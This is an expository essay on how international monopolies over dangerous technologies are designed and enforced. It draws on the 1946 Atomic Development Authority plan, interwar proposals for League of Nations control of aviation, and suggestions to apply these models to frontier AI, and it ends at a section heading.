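# International monopolies over dangerous technologies: how they are designed, enforced and justified

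## What an international monopoly is and what its designers must decide

An international monopoly over a technology gives one jointly run institution the sole right to carry out a certain activity, called the reserved activity, and bars all governments, companies and universities outside it from doing the same. A common example is uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 to produce reactor fuel or, if continued long enough, material for a bomb. Governments and scholars have mostly proposed such monopolies for technologies that have large civilian uses and could also decide a war. They focused on aviation between the world wars and on nuclear energy after 1945. More recently, some writers have revived the idea for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

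The best-known design dates from March 1946, when *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) advised the US State Department to seek an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own or lease the world's uranium, run every plant able to make bomb material, and leave the harmless uses of atomic energy to everyone else. Governments never set it up, but it remains the model that later designers copy or argue against. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and found that one use of the 1946 plans is to make very ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

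### Why forbid the plant as well as the bomb

The main alternative to a monopoly is an inspection regime, in which states run the activity themselves and an external body checks how they use it. Its weakness is that inspectors cannot measure a state's intentions. If a government has promised to make only reactor fuel at its enrichment plant, an inspector can measure what enters and leaves the plant and report that nothing is missing today, but has no way to measure what the government will want from the plant in three years, which the government itself may not know. The closer the activity brings a state to a weapon, the more the regime depends on those intentions.

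Under a monopoly, an inspector only has to find a prohibited facility to establish a violation. Barnard and colleagues argued that once only the international institution may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal whatever the owner plans to do with the ore, so other states need not wait for proof of misuse. They called the opening of such a mine a "red light" in itself. The same holds for a reactor that makes plutonium or an enrichment plant. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, also attributes this reasoning to Bernard Baruch, the American delegate who presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. On this account, verification becomes relatively simple if a national authority's mere possession of an enrichment plant is a clear violation.

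The argument is good, but its first advocates somewhat overstated it when they took a forbidden mine as an unambiguous sign of warlike purposes. The mine is unambiguous evidence only of a breach. A government might open it because it plans a war, or because it has come to suspect that a rival is already cheating, which Barnard and colleagues themselves counted among the strong incentives to secret work. The rule spares other states an argument about whether a violation has occurred, but they still have to judge why the government committed it.

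An international monopoly also depends on someone being able to detect the plant. In 1946 the consultants could reply that the whole effort, from mine to bomb, was too large to hide. If the reserved activity fits in an ordinary building, or looks like a lawful business from outside, its existence may be as hard to establish as its purpose. Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear comparison make this point about AI, which is digital and hard to detect.

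### Three arrangements that have some of the parts

States can run a laboratory jointly without barring others from the same work. European states run a particle physics laboratory at Geneva under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). The members pay according to national income, each has one vote in the governing council, and the organisation must keep out of military work and make its results generally available. It has no power to stop anyone else from building an accelerator, and its own laboratories must, as far as their aims allow, avoid duplicating research already under way in the members' institutes. A member may also withhold any information whose release it thinks would harm its security. These terms suit particle physics, where a second laboratory threatens nobody. A proposal for an AI laboratory modelled on CERN therefore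 leaves the question of exclusion open unless it also includes a ban.

The reverse case is inspection without joint operation, as under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the text published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, every member that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promises not to make or acquire one. These states also accept checks on all their fissile material, meaning uranium-235, plutonium and similar material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and on the uranium or thorium it comes from. A separate, older body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), does the checking. Its inspectors account for the material, and its governing board reports breaches to the UN Security Council.

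Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty preserves an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so a national enrichment plant is lawful as long as its owner declares it and lets inspectors in. Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A state can therefore build enrichment capacity openly and lawfully, and still have it when it withdraws. An international monopoly is meant to prevent this. The IAEA's Statute authorises the agency to acquire its own plants where existing ones are inadequate, but does not give it the exclusive right to run such plants.

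Countries can also exclude others without sharing anything with them. Supply denial does this by withholding the materials, machines or chips that the activity needs, usually through export controls that a few supplier states agree on. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the current example of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which restrict sales to China of certain AI chips and the equipment for making them. The excluded country has no vote in the arrangement and receives nothing from it. No rule forbids it from making the chips itself, and the denial gives it a strong reason to try.

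| Arrangement | Who carries on the activity | May others do it? | Means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| International monopoly (the 1946 proposal) | One jointly run institution | No | Any other plant is a violation |
| Joint research (CERN) | A joint laboratory, alongside national ones | Yes | None |
| Inspection regime (the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA) | States and their companies | Yes, for peaceful purposes | Inspectors account for the material |
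| Supply denial (AI chip controls) | Supplier states and their customers | Yes, if they can manage without the supplies | Suppliers refuse to sell |

Real arrangements mix these types. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, includes some supply denial. Its members may not provide fissile material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is subject to IAEA checks, which the treaty calls safeguards.

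### Six design decisions

Designers of an international monopoly must decide what to reserve for it, who will operate it, how to detect violations, how to respond to them, who votes, and how to treat states that never joined and have not consented to the rules.

The designers must reserve enough activities to the monopoly to prevent others from building the weapon, without denying people benefits they could safely have. Barnard and colleagues reserved uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives, but not activities such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors. They admitted that the line was neither sharp nor permanent, and wanted the institution to keep redrawing it as the technology changed. Drawing such a line is harder for a technology with very general uses. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear analogy object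 that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has applications across the whole economy.

Choosing an operator means deciding who will staff and own the plants, and where they will be. The institution can recruit its own people from many countries or license national laboratories to act for it. Location matters because every plant stands on some state's soil, and that state can seize it. The solution proposed in 1946, called strategic balance, was to spread the institution's plants among countries so that no state would gain an advantage by seizing those on its territory. Part of this idea survives in the IAEA's Statute, which requires the agency to store any fissile material it holds so that no one country or region has large amounts of it.

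Detection raises a general problem in arms control, the transparency–security trade-off. Inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also expose the inspected state to attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives the example of a military base, where inspectors who come to confirm that it holds no prohibited weapons may also learn how to strike it. Where the trade-off is severe, no level of inspection satisfies both sides. A monopoly probably eases the trade-off at the institution's own plants, where the host state has fewer secrets to protect. It remains a problem in the search for undeclared plants, which leads inspectors to the places a government most wants to keep closed.

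Designers must also consider breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to gain a decisive capability after openly seizing a plant or secretly starting its own. If breakout time is shorter than the time other states need to notice, agree and act, even the best inspectors cannot give enough warning to stop the violator. Barnard and colleagues estimated roughly that a government that diverted the fuel of a single power reactor, running on material treated to make it unfit for bombs, might need two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons. They added that new techniques could undo that protection, so the figure is best read as a guess about 1946 technology.

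Responses to a violation range from publicity to force. At the mild end, the IAEA's board can call on the state to remedy the violation, report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly, cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials that the agency or its members supplied. It can also recommend that the membership suspend a persistent violator. Near the other end, Baruch asked for automatic punishment.

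Votes matter more in a monopoly than in other international bodies, because a state that loses a vote can't pursue the technology on its own. A CERN member that dislikes the council's choice of accelerator can build a different one at home, but a member of a nuclear monopoly that dislikes where reactors are placed can't build its own. Existing bodies show some possible compromises. The CERN council requires two-thirds of all members to approve a major new programme. The IAEA's board gives each of its members one vote and settles most questions by simple majority, but it reserves seats for the ten states most advanced in atomic technology, and for the most advanced state in any of eight world regions not represented among those ten. The IAEA's full membership elects the other 22 board members.

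Designers must decide how to deal with states that do not join. A treaty binds only its members, but a monopoly is worth little if a capable state can stay out and build what it likes. Designers can offer benefit sharing (whatever members or abstaining states receive in return for giving up the reserved activity), deny supplies, or make threats. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, combines the first two. Participating states would share the benefits of AI broadly and jointly restrict essential inputs to countries that stay out. Hatz records the objection that such clubs of advanced states risk hardening the division between states that have the technology and those that do not. Critics have made the same complaint about the nuclear regime.

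### Research and policing in one body

The 1946 design went beyond exclusive operation by putting research, production and policing in the same institution, partly for reasons of staffing. Inspectors must know the technology at least as well as any violator, because they cannot recognise a type of factory they have never heard of. People with that expertise will not spend their careers only checking other people's work. Barnard and colleagues thought that a job limited to policing might attract the sort of man who had joined the prohibition squads, the American police units that hunted illegal alcohol, while a body that also developed atomic power could recruit as the young airlines had done. They also thought that an institution that designs its own plants could choose layouts, processes and even ore deposits that make diversion easy to spot.

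An institution that develops the technology itself can also offer members something in return for giving up their national programmes. Electricity, isotopes or access to a frontier AI system would be more attractive to them than the prospect of more inspectors. Ho and colleagues suggest that building advanced AI collectively or distributing its benefits could draw states into a system of rules, though they label this idea speculative.

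The IAEA has part of this combination, since its tasks still include both promoting atomic energy and applying safeguards against its military use. When governments had just agreed the agency's Statute, *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) put the union of these two functions first among the features that would make it unique among international organisations. However, the IAEA has never had to inspect a world monopoly of its own, so its record offers little evidence of how well an agency could do that.

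American experience counts against the merger. In 1954 Congress gave the federal Atomic Energy Commission the job of encouraging nuclear power as well as regulating its safety. During the 1960s a growing number of critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants were too lax. By 1974, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the law dividing the Atomic Energy Commission that October, and a separate regulator and a separate research administration opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle 2025). The parallel with an international monopoly is loose, because critics accused the Atomic Energy Commission of leniency towards an industry it wanted to see grow, whereas a world authority would be judging plants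 it ran itself. That looks like a worse conflict of interest, though rival member governments would have their own motives for exposing lapses.

The concentration of power is a harder objection to answer. Under the 1946 design, the institution responsible for preventing atomic bombs would also have been the only one legally allowed to research better ones. Barnard and colleagues saw the danger of over-centralising. They wanted to give the Authority only the functions that security required, and they proposed an overseeing body, perhaps the Security Council, that would work much like a congressional budget committee. But they justified combining prevention and research by arguing that the Authority must know more than anyone else in the field, and an overseer that knows less than the body it oversees depends on that body for most of its information.

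Ho and colleagues divide the work differently. One of their model institutions would develop advanced AI or spread access to it, and another would set standards and possibly monitor compliance. For the first, they cite the Atomic Development Authority as a precedent for an organisation that holds a dangerous technology. For the second, they look to the IAEA and two other existing bodies. Separating the jobs removes the conflict of interest, but it also removes the expertise that the 1946 consultants thought policing required. The IAEA's Statute has a more modest safeguard for a body that keeps both jobs. The agency's inspectors must also examine its own operations, and the agency must immediately correct any failure they find, but those inspectors answer to the same director general as the operators.

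## The interwar plans to put military and civil aviation under the League of Nations

Between the world wars many people in Europe, and above all in Britain, believed that bombing could decide a war within days or weeks. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) calls this the theory of the knock-out blow. P. R. C. Groves, a former British air representative at the League of Nations, popularised it in *The Times* in March 1922. He wrote that each side in the next war would immediately attack the other's dockyards, factories and great cities, with thousands of bombers carrying explosives, incendiaries and poison gas. Civilian morale would break and the government would have to surrender. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving in the coalition government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". In the same speech he spoke favourably,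 though without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

The plans of the 1930s rested on a forecast that aircraft alone could win a war, which the Second World War showed to be overstated. The plans are still among the closest precedents for the atomic plans of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, suggest that they may be the next best analogy for studying how great powers tried to avoid an arms race in a new technology.

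### The conversion problem

Disbanding the air forces would not have removed the danger of bombing, because airliners could carry bombs. Groves pointed this out in 1922, when British airlines were few and weak compared with their continental rivals. Without air forces, the country with the most airliners would have had the strongest bomber fleet.

Ten years later this was the official view at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The French delegation wrote in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) that placing weapons on a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. It added that air forces had to keep growing to avoid falling behind civil aviation, so even peaceful development fed the arms race. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in July 1934 that he did not think any government had explicitly opposed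 abolishing military aviation, but that governments generally recognised abolition was impracticable without effective measures against the misuse of civil aircraft (Hansard, 1934).

### The Tardieu plan

The Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments opened in February 1932. In theory, the delegates only had to fill in the numbers in a draft treaty that had taken six years to prepare (Davies, *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, 2004). But on 5 February, before the general debate had started, the French war minister, André Tardieu, presented his own plan. The Spectator (1932) called the proposals "generally unexpected".

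The plan, printed in the League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932), sorted aeroplanes by their empty weight and set separate limits for seaplanes and airships. Tardieu used the letters *x*, *y* and *z* in place of all the figures, which he left for experts to settle.

| Aeroplanes | Who could hold them | What the League could do |
|---|---|---|
| Civil, up to *x* tons | Anyone | Nothing |
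| Civil, above *x* tons | An international air transport service under the League | Requisition them at any time |
| Military, up to *z* tons | Any state with an air force | Nothing |
| Military, between *z* and *y* tons | States that promised to lend them to the League | Inspect them permanently, and call on them for common action |
| Military, above *y* tons | The League's own air force | Station and command them |

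The reserved activity was therefore operating heavy aircraft, both civil and military. States that owned the heaviest bombers would transfer them to the League, which would decide where to station them and organise their command. A heavy aircraft under national control would have been a breach whatever its owner intended, much as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 design. In April, however, the French delegation conceded that weight and volume might not be enough to distinguish harmless aircraft from dangerous ones, and that the treaty might also have to limit engine power.

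States would have to lend their medium bombers when the League took common action under Article 16 of its Covenant, which provided for sanctions against a member that went to war in breach of its obligations. Tardieu also wanted a standing police force of national contingents that could occupy a threatened area before fighting began. France offered this force a mixed brigade, a light naval division, and a group of reconnaissance and fighter aircraft.

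The plan weakened the monopoly in two ways. A state that was bombed in violation of the plan's rules could immediately use all its aircraft, including those it had promised to the League, provided only that it notified the League. Perhaps no government would have signed without this exception, but it let the state under attack decide for itself whether the rules had been broken, when both sides might claim that the other had bombed first. The plan also did not settle who would order the League's force into action, or by what vote. Tardieu listed compulsory arbitration, a definition of the aggressor and guarantees of a rapid decision among the conditions without which his proposals would be "ineffective and even unthinkable", but left the details for later. No undertaking would bind anyone until every party had ratified the treaty.

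### Airlines under international ownership

The April memorandum gave more detail on the civil side. Only International Air Transport Unions could own transport aircraft above the limit, though they could pass them to international companies that would run the routes under their supervision. All European countries would have to belong to the same Union. Each Union would have an assembly of member states, a council and a managing committee, with voting rules "to be determined". The companies would take their pilots and managers from the member states in a fair proportion, also to be determined, and the Unions would share out aircraft orders among the members' factories. The French delegation promised savings as well as security, since a single system would end duplicate routes and reduce government subsidies.

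The states would still own the airfields. Members would promise never to requisition or capture the Unions' aircraft, but a government that broke this promise could seize and arm any aircraft on its airfields, so breakout time would have been very short. The League's right of requisition would have been useful mainly for aircraft that were elsewhere at the time.

A British committee went further in a scheme that its secretary, the editor Jonathan Griffin, published in 1935. According to Holman, the committee wanted a corporation called World Airways to own every aircraft and aerodrome in the world, under a directorate of transport ministers. No country would supply more than 10 per cent of the staff. The corporation would sell its shares to the public through post offices and could not insure its property against war, so that ordinary shareholders would lose money from a war anywhere. In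 a crisis it could withdraw its aircraft from the countries involved. Two-thirds of the signatories, excluding any at war, could order the whole fleet to be used against a state they had declared an aggressor.

### An air force to enforce the monopoly

Many campaigners doubted that control of airlines would be enough, and wanted the League to have a permanent air force as insurance. David Davies, a philanthropist, was the most persistent of them in Britain. Lawry (2022) considers his part in this campaign far more important than his brief service as a Liberal MP. In 1932 he founded the New Commonwealth Society to promote an international police force. It had only 1,772 members by 1936, according to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, but its council was influential, and Winston Churchill became its president that year.

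David Davies wanted a force stronger than any possible enemy, including states outside the League such as the United States and the Soviet Union. The League would command the force, which would protect only states that contributed and could not intervene in any member's domestic affairs.

Philip Noel Baker, an internationalist and former professor of international relations, published perhaps the most influential design in 1934. His force would recruit airmen from all over Europe, probably by quota, who would owe allegiance to the League alone. Its chief of staff would come from a small country such as Sweden or the Netherlands, because no great power would trust an officer from a rival. Its bases would also be in smaller countries, so that no powerful government could seize the aircraft and use them against a weaker neighbour. The 1946 consultants later preferred to balance their plants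 among the powers. Noel Baker's choice made seizure by the host less dangerous but left the bases exposed to outside attack, so he wanted underground hangars and anti-aircraft guns. Others took less care to avoid territory ruled by a great power. L. E. O. Charlton, a former air commodore, chose French-ruled Tunis for the main base, and the New Commonwealth Society chose British-ruled Palestine.

Noel Baker thought that a League force of a thousand aircraft would be enough for Europe at first, and that it would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European states were spending on their air forces. He wanted the force to have fighters but no bombers. Once states had disbanded their air forces, the League's fighters would face only converted airliners, which they could easily outperform, and they could also destroy the aerodromes from which an aggressor was operating. If the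 aggressor still went on bombing cities, the League would, as a last resort, arm the rest of the world's civil aircraft and bomb the aggressor's cities until it stopped. The plan was meant to rid the world of bombers, but it still allowed the League to bomb civilians, and it relied for this on civil aircraft being easy to convert, which was the danger it was meant to guard against.

These schemes differ from most later monopolies because the institution would have held the dangerous weapon and used it to stop anyone else from acquiring one, whereas the atomic plans of 1946 would mainly have reserved mines and plants for an international authority. If a bomber fleet could strike within hours, diplomats would have no time to assemble a coalition, and only a standing force like the one proposed for the League could respond. William McDougall, a psychologist who published one of the first full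 proposals in 1927, argued that a fairly small force would be enough if it was the only one, because resistance would be hopeless.

The plan's weak point was that the force could be small and cheap only after everyone else had disarmed, and states had little reason to disarm before the force could protect them. By 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would not join, so Charlton calculated that the force would have to be a third stronger than the largest remaining national air force. That meant some 3,000 aircraft, three times Noel Baker's figure, and a police force that would have to compete in the arms race.

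Critics also questioned who would command and crew the force. J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the British Air Ministry, did not believe that any nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace. Some writers proposed separate national contingents, which infringed sovereignty less. Charlton and most others insisted on mixed units because they thought only these could create an international loyalty. Aldous Huxley thought it inconceivable that French and Germans, or Americans and Japanese, would man such a force together. Helena Swanwick, a pacifist, warned that a state expecting the League to rule against it might attack first. Some on the left also worried about who would control the League itself. The journalist H. N. Brailsford wrote that the League of his day would use such a force to create a "stifling international despotism".

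### How governments responded

Several European governments welcomed the main idea. In speeches collected in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932), the Spanish delegate asked for all military aviation to be abolished, together with the internationalisation of commercial flying. The Belgian delegate supported banning bombers on similar terms, and the Finnish delegate expressed "the greatest satisfaction" at the French proposals.

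The peace treaties had disarmed Germany and the other states defeated in 1918, and the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany any air force. Tardieu's text let a state keep medium bombers only within the air force it was "entitled to possess", so France would have kept some and Germany none. Count Apponyi of Hungary told the conference that his country could not give up arms it did not have, and asked for the same rules for all. The Bulgarian delegate, however, favoured an international army as one possible solution, provided it came with legal equality. Even Lord Cecil, a British architect of the League, said that the proposals began at the wrong end. According to the Rotorua Morning Post (1932), he asked whether France was ready to abandon all the weapons forbidden to the defeated powers.

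The suspicion that France meant to freeze its advantage was at first well founded. The historian Davies found that French policy in early 1932 included keeping the Versailles limits on Germany permanently. Louis Aubert, who helped devise the plan, privately called its central idea of common action against aggressors "unreal", but "real as a tactic" for winning over public opinion. Davies also shows that French policy had changed by November 1932, when a new government proposed that the continental European states keep only militias, while an international commission controlled the heavier weapons, which would stay in their countries of origin. The French army's chiefs objected strongly and Tardieu himself attacked the proposal in the press, which suggests that the government made it sincerely.

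The British cabinet had decided in December 1931 to give no security guarantees in Europe beyond the Locarno treaties of 1925, and Davies writes that it ignored the Tardieu plan. British delegates also insisted on keeping the right to bomb for "police" purposes in the empire. Outside government, the Air League, a lobby for British air power, argued that abolishing military aircraft and internationalising civil aviation would prevent Britain from meeting its imperial responsibilities. It later added that the proposed international police would be "a plain military force armed with weapons of immense power". The government was more open to international control of airlines. In February 1933, according to the press report *Regulation of Aviation*, the British delegate Anthony Eden told the conference that air disarmament was impossible without international control of civil flying.

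The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, replied that his country's geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable. On 3 April 1933 the United States, Canada, Japan and Argentina declared that the difficulties outside Europe were "insuperable". The Canadian delegate had already said that he did not want the League to become a "super-State". American airlines also stood to lose their business, because an international owner would have taken their large aeroplanes. The League of Nations' *Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932) lists 32 American companies, all privately owned, flying 111 domestic routes. Most of the country's more than 10,000 civil aeroplanes were small, and a weight limit would probably have spared them.

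### The end of the talks, and Article 45

The conference came closest to agreement in a resolution of 23 July 1932. The resolution absolutely prohibited air attacks on civilians and promised to abolish all bombing from the air if governments first agreed how to enforce the ban. Civil aircraft above certain limits would come under an international regime, except in regions where this was unsuitable. In October the Spanish delegate, Madariaga (1932), set out the remaining work in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*. A subcommittee had drafted regulations for civil flying but had left supervision and the international regime for later, and the conference's technical bodies had not yet studied how many military aircraft each state might keep.

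The Disarmament Conference never finished its work on the plans. Its Air Commission last met on 17 March 1933, a British minister later told Parliament (Hansard, 1936). Germany, by then under Hitler, left the conference for good that October, and the remaining delegates adjourned it in June 1934. In March 1935 the British prime minister still held that a League police force was neither practicable nor desirable at that time (Hansard, 1935).

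The idea revived during the Second World War. At the 1944 civil aviation conference in Chicago, Australia and New Zealand proposed a world authority that would own the aircraft on the main international routes. The Southland Times' *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944) remarked that the proposal came from countries weak in air power, which had most to gain from it. Commercial interests divided Britain and the United States, the two most important countries. *Wings for Peace*, a Labour Party pamphlet, proposed a strong international organisation that, according to *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), would also have protected British aviation against American competition. Most American internationalists, like their government and airlines, wanted minimal regulation.

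The proposals for military aviation partly survived in the United Nations Charter of 1945. Under Article 43, members undertake to make forces available to the Security Council through special agreements. Article 45 adds that they must hold national air force contingents immediately available for urgent joint action. The historian Waqar Zaidi, writing for Cambridge University Press, traces Article 45 to the interwar proposals. The article is much weaker than what Tardieu or Noel Baker wanted, because the aircraft and crews remain national and the Charter does not forbid any state to have bombers. It is closer to Cecil's 1922 scheme, under which League members would have earmarked aeroplanes to crush any sudden air attack.

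Even this arrangement has never operated, because the size and readiness of the contingents depend on special agreements under Article 43, and no member has ever concluded one. The military staffs of the five permanent members of the Security Council tried to settle the general terms in 1946 and 1947, but could not agree on what each power should contribute. Holman attributes the failure to Cold War politics.

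## The 1946 design for an Atomic Development Authority

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons, that no single nation could keep a monopoly of them, and that atomic energy needed international control. The following January the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study what safeguards this would require. The committee passed the detailed work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public body that had supplied electricity to the wartime bomb project. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. The consultants worked on the problem for more than seven weeks, visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and produced what is now usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal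 report.

They had expected only to list some options and their weaknesses. But by mid-March, according to *Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity* (Borghi, 2019), Oppenheimer had won the others over to a single plan. The plan owed much to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who hoped to extend the openness of science to relations between states. Oppenheimer thought that permanent peace would need a world government but saw no chance of one emerging from the war, so he proposed a "partial renunciation" of sovereignty, limited to uranium mines, atomic plants and laboratories. The State Department published the report on 28 March as a basis for discussion, not as policy. Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly revived the report's concept of international control in 2024, this time for AI.

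### Why inspectors alone would fail

Many early proposals would have outlawed atomic bombs and let each state run its own atomic industry under inspection. The consultants first tried to make such a system work. But civilian and military production share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single enrichment plant. These inspectors would have to question staff of every rank as well as read the meters, and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. They would also see industrial secrets. Governments might obstruct, threaten or bribe them, or be accused of doing so. The consultants expected Americans to resent such inspection as much as anyone.

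*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, separated the technical arguments from the political ones. The overlap between civilian and military processes and the need for expert inspectors are technical problems, but most of the other objections concern staffing, friction and suspicion. The consultants also put most weight on politics, and called national rivalry "the heart of the difficulty". If each great power owned plants that it could convert to making bombs, each would fear the others' plants and so have a strong reason to start secret work. Better instruments would not remove this motive, but international ownership might, because no government would have its own plant to race with.

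An agency with only police duties would have trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors, whose motive Barnard and the other consultants called "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". It would also risk falling behind the technology. The enrichment plants of 1946, for example, were hard to hide because they were enormous and used a great deal of electricity. The consultants thought this would probably always be true, but added that it was "not a law of nature". Somebody might invent a smaller process, so they wanted the Authority to lead in every branch of the technology, including atomic explosives.

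Later experience has partly contradicted the consultants. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of critical lecture notes, points out that today's rules let states enrich uranium and extract plutonium, and rely on the kind of inspection the consultants had dismissed. An inspectorate can also, evidently, borrow technical knowledge. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that all IAEA inspectors train at Los Alamos on measuring instruments, many of which the laboratory's staff developed. The IAEA therefore depends on one member state's weapons laboratory for this knowledge. Its record is weaker evidence against the argument from rivalry, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires checks only in states without the bomb.

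### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants wanted to reserve only dangerous atomic work for the Authority. To identify it, Barnard and colleagues named three problems that any bomb-maker has to solve: obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making a weapon from the result. They classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of these problems, even if the operator could not solve the other two. A plant was also dangerous if minor changes would let it solve one. An activity was safe if, with a minimum of supervision, it could not physically contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators intended.

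A plant could meet this test by holding or making too little fissile material to matter, or by using only denatured material. Denaturing means mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element. The mixture still works as reactor fuel, but the consultants believed nobody knew how to make an effective bomb from it. Isotopes of one element behave alike chemically, so a violator would need a complex plant to separate them.

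| Activity | Who could carry it on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | The Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Leads to weapons |
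| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Anyone | Cannot contribute to a bomb |
| Running small reactors for research or to make isotopes | States, under licence | Little material, and denatured |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | States, under licence and closer supervision | Diversion would be slow and conspicuous |

The monopoly depended on control of uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. It also covered thorium as a precaution, because a state that had illegally obtained a fair amount of uranium could use it to make bomb material from thorium. The *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) records that the scientific committee of the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission accepted that these two elements were unique.

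The Authority also had to find the ore. The consultants knew that uranium was widespread, but understood from geologists that rich deposits formed only under very special conditions, which would limit the area to survey. By the 1950s, Summerscales writes, uranium had proved more abundant than believed, and controlling the mines was no longer workable. This would have badly damaged the design, because the consultants had hoped that control of raw materials would be complete enough to make other large-scale inspection unnecessary. Without that control, the Authority would have had to search for hidden plants.

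The safe reactors, which could be licensed, would depend on the dangerous ones reserved for the Authority, because only the Authority's plants could make their fuel. Making the fuel would also release large amounts of energy, which the Authority could supply as heat or electricity. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. If atomic power became a large industry, about half of it would therefore be an international monopoly, and governments and companies could compete for the rest.

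The consultants rejected a total monopoly, although it would have been easier to define, because it would have disrupted industry in the United States and elsewhere. They also expected people to resent its restrictions and eventually stop supporting their security purpose. A total monopoly would have brought back some of the suspicion and deceit that they feared from inspecting national plants. They thought the Authority would benefit from having independent laboratories around it, since contact with outside experts would make it less likely to become an insular bureaucracy. Barnard and colleagues also argued against banning atomic energy altogether, on the grounds that policing could not eliminate the desire for knowledge and that the peaceful uses could help to hold a security system together.

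The line between safe and dangerous activities would move if scientists learned to make bombs from denatured material or discovered that some other element could replace uranium. The Authority would do its own weapons research partly to discover such changes first.

Moving an activity to the dangerous list could mean taking working plants away from their owners. Barnard and colleagues asked how the Authority might do this but gave no answer. They assumed that some changes would need approval from national governments and others from a UN body, and that the Authority could decide the rest by itself. They left it to whoever wrote the charter to say which changes fell into each group. Under the plan, a government could not tell how much it might later have to give up, or who would decide.

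### Strategic balance

In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, so other governments' only protection was to trust American intentions or start secret programmes. Strategic balance was meant to change this, and Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority's charter to include a plan for where its plants and stocks would go.

The Authority could not defend these plants against the countries they stood in. The consultants thought a UN guard might be desirable but could be "little more than a token". They relied instead on other states having time to respond to a seizure. If a government sent troops into an international plant, everyone would recognise the violation immediately. The government would not yet have a bomb, because the Authority would have chosen plant designs that were hard to misuse, kept its stocks of bomb material small, and denatured or diluted them as far as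 practicable. The consultants estimated that a year or more would pass before the violator could make enough weapons to influence a war. In that time other states could prepare their defence, and those with Authority plants on their own soil could take them over and make bombs too.

Strategic balance was therefore a form of delayed deterrence. The consultants openly planned for the collapse of the United Nations or the Authority. One of their six criteria in the Acheson–Lilienthal report was that a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure if the plan failed. The economist Jacob Viner had suggested in late 1945 that fear of retaliation might restrain a state that already had atomic bombs. The consultants stressed that there was little defence against such weapons, but their answer to a seizure uses similar reasoning.

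The consultants promised that no "major powers" need feel insecure, but a small country without a plant would have depended on one of those powers to act for it. Nuclear Policy 101 notes that enforcement relied heavily on states being willing to go to war. The one-year estimate also seems to assume that the violator would start work on a weapon only after the seizure. A government that had secretly trained a team and prepared the other parts of a weapon would need less time.

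Balance also had a drawback that the consultants did not discuss. The Authority would have to put bomb-capable plants, and people who knew how to run them, in countries that had neither. If the system broke down after ten years, more governments would be close to having a bomb than when it began, although some of them would probably have come that close without the Authority.

The dangerous plants would be allocated among countries on security grounds. A host country could choose the site within its borders, and the Authority would supply electricity or steam at the plant for the host to distribute as it liked. For licensed power reactors, the consultants suggested competitive bids, expecting countries with little coal, oil or water power to bid the most. That would have put reactors where electricity was otherwise expensive, but a poor country that badly needed the power might have been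 outbid.

### Licences, staff and oversight

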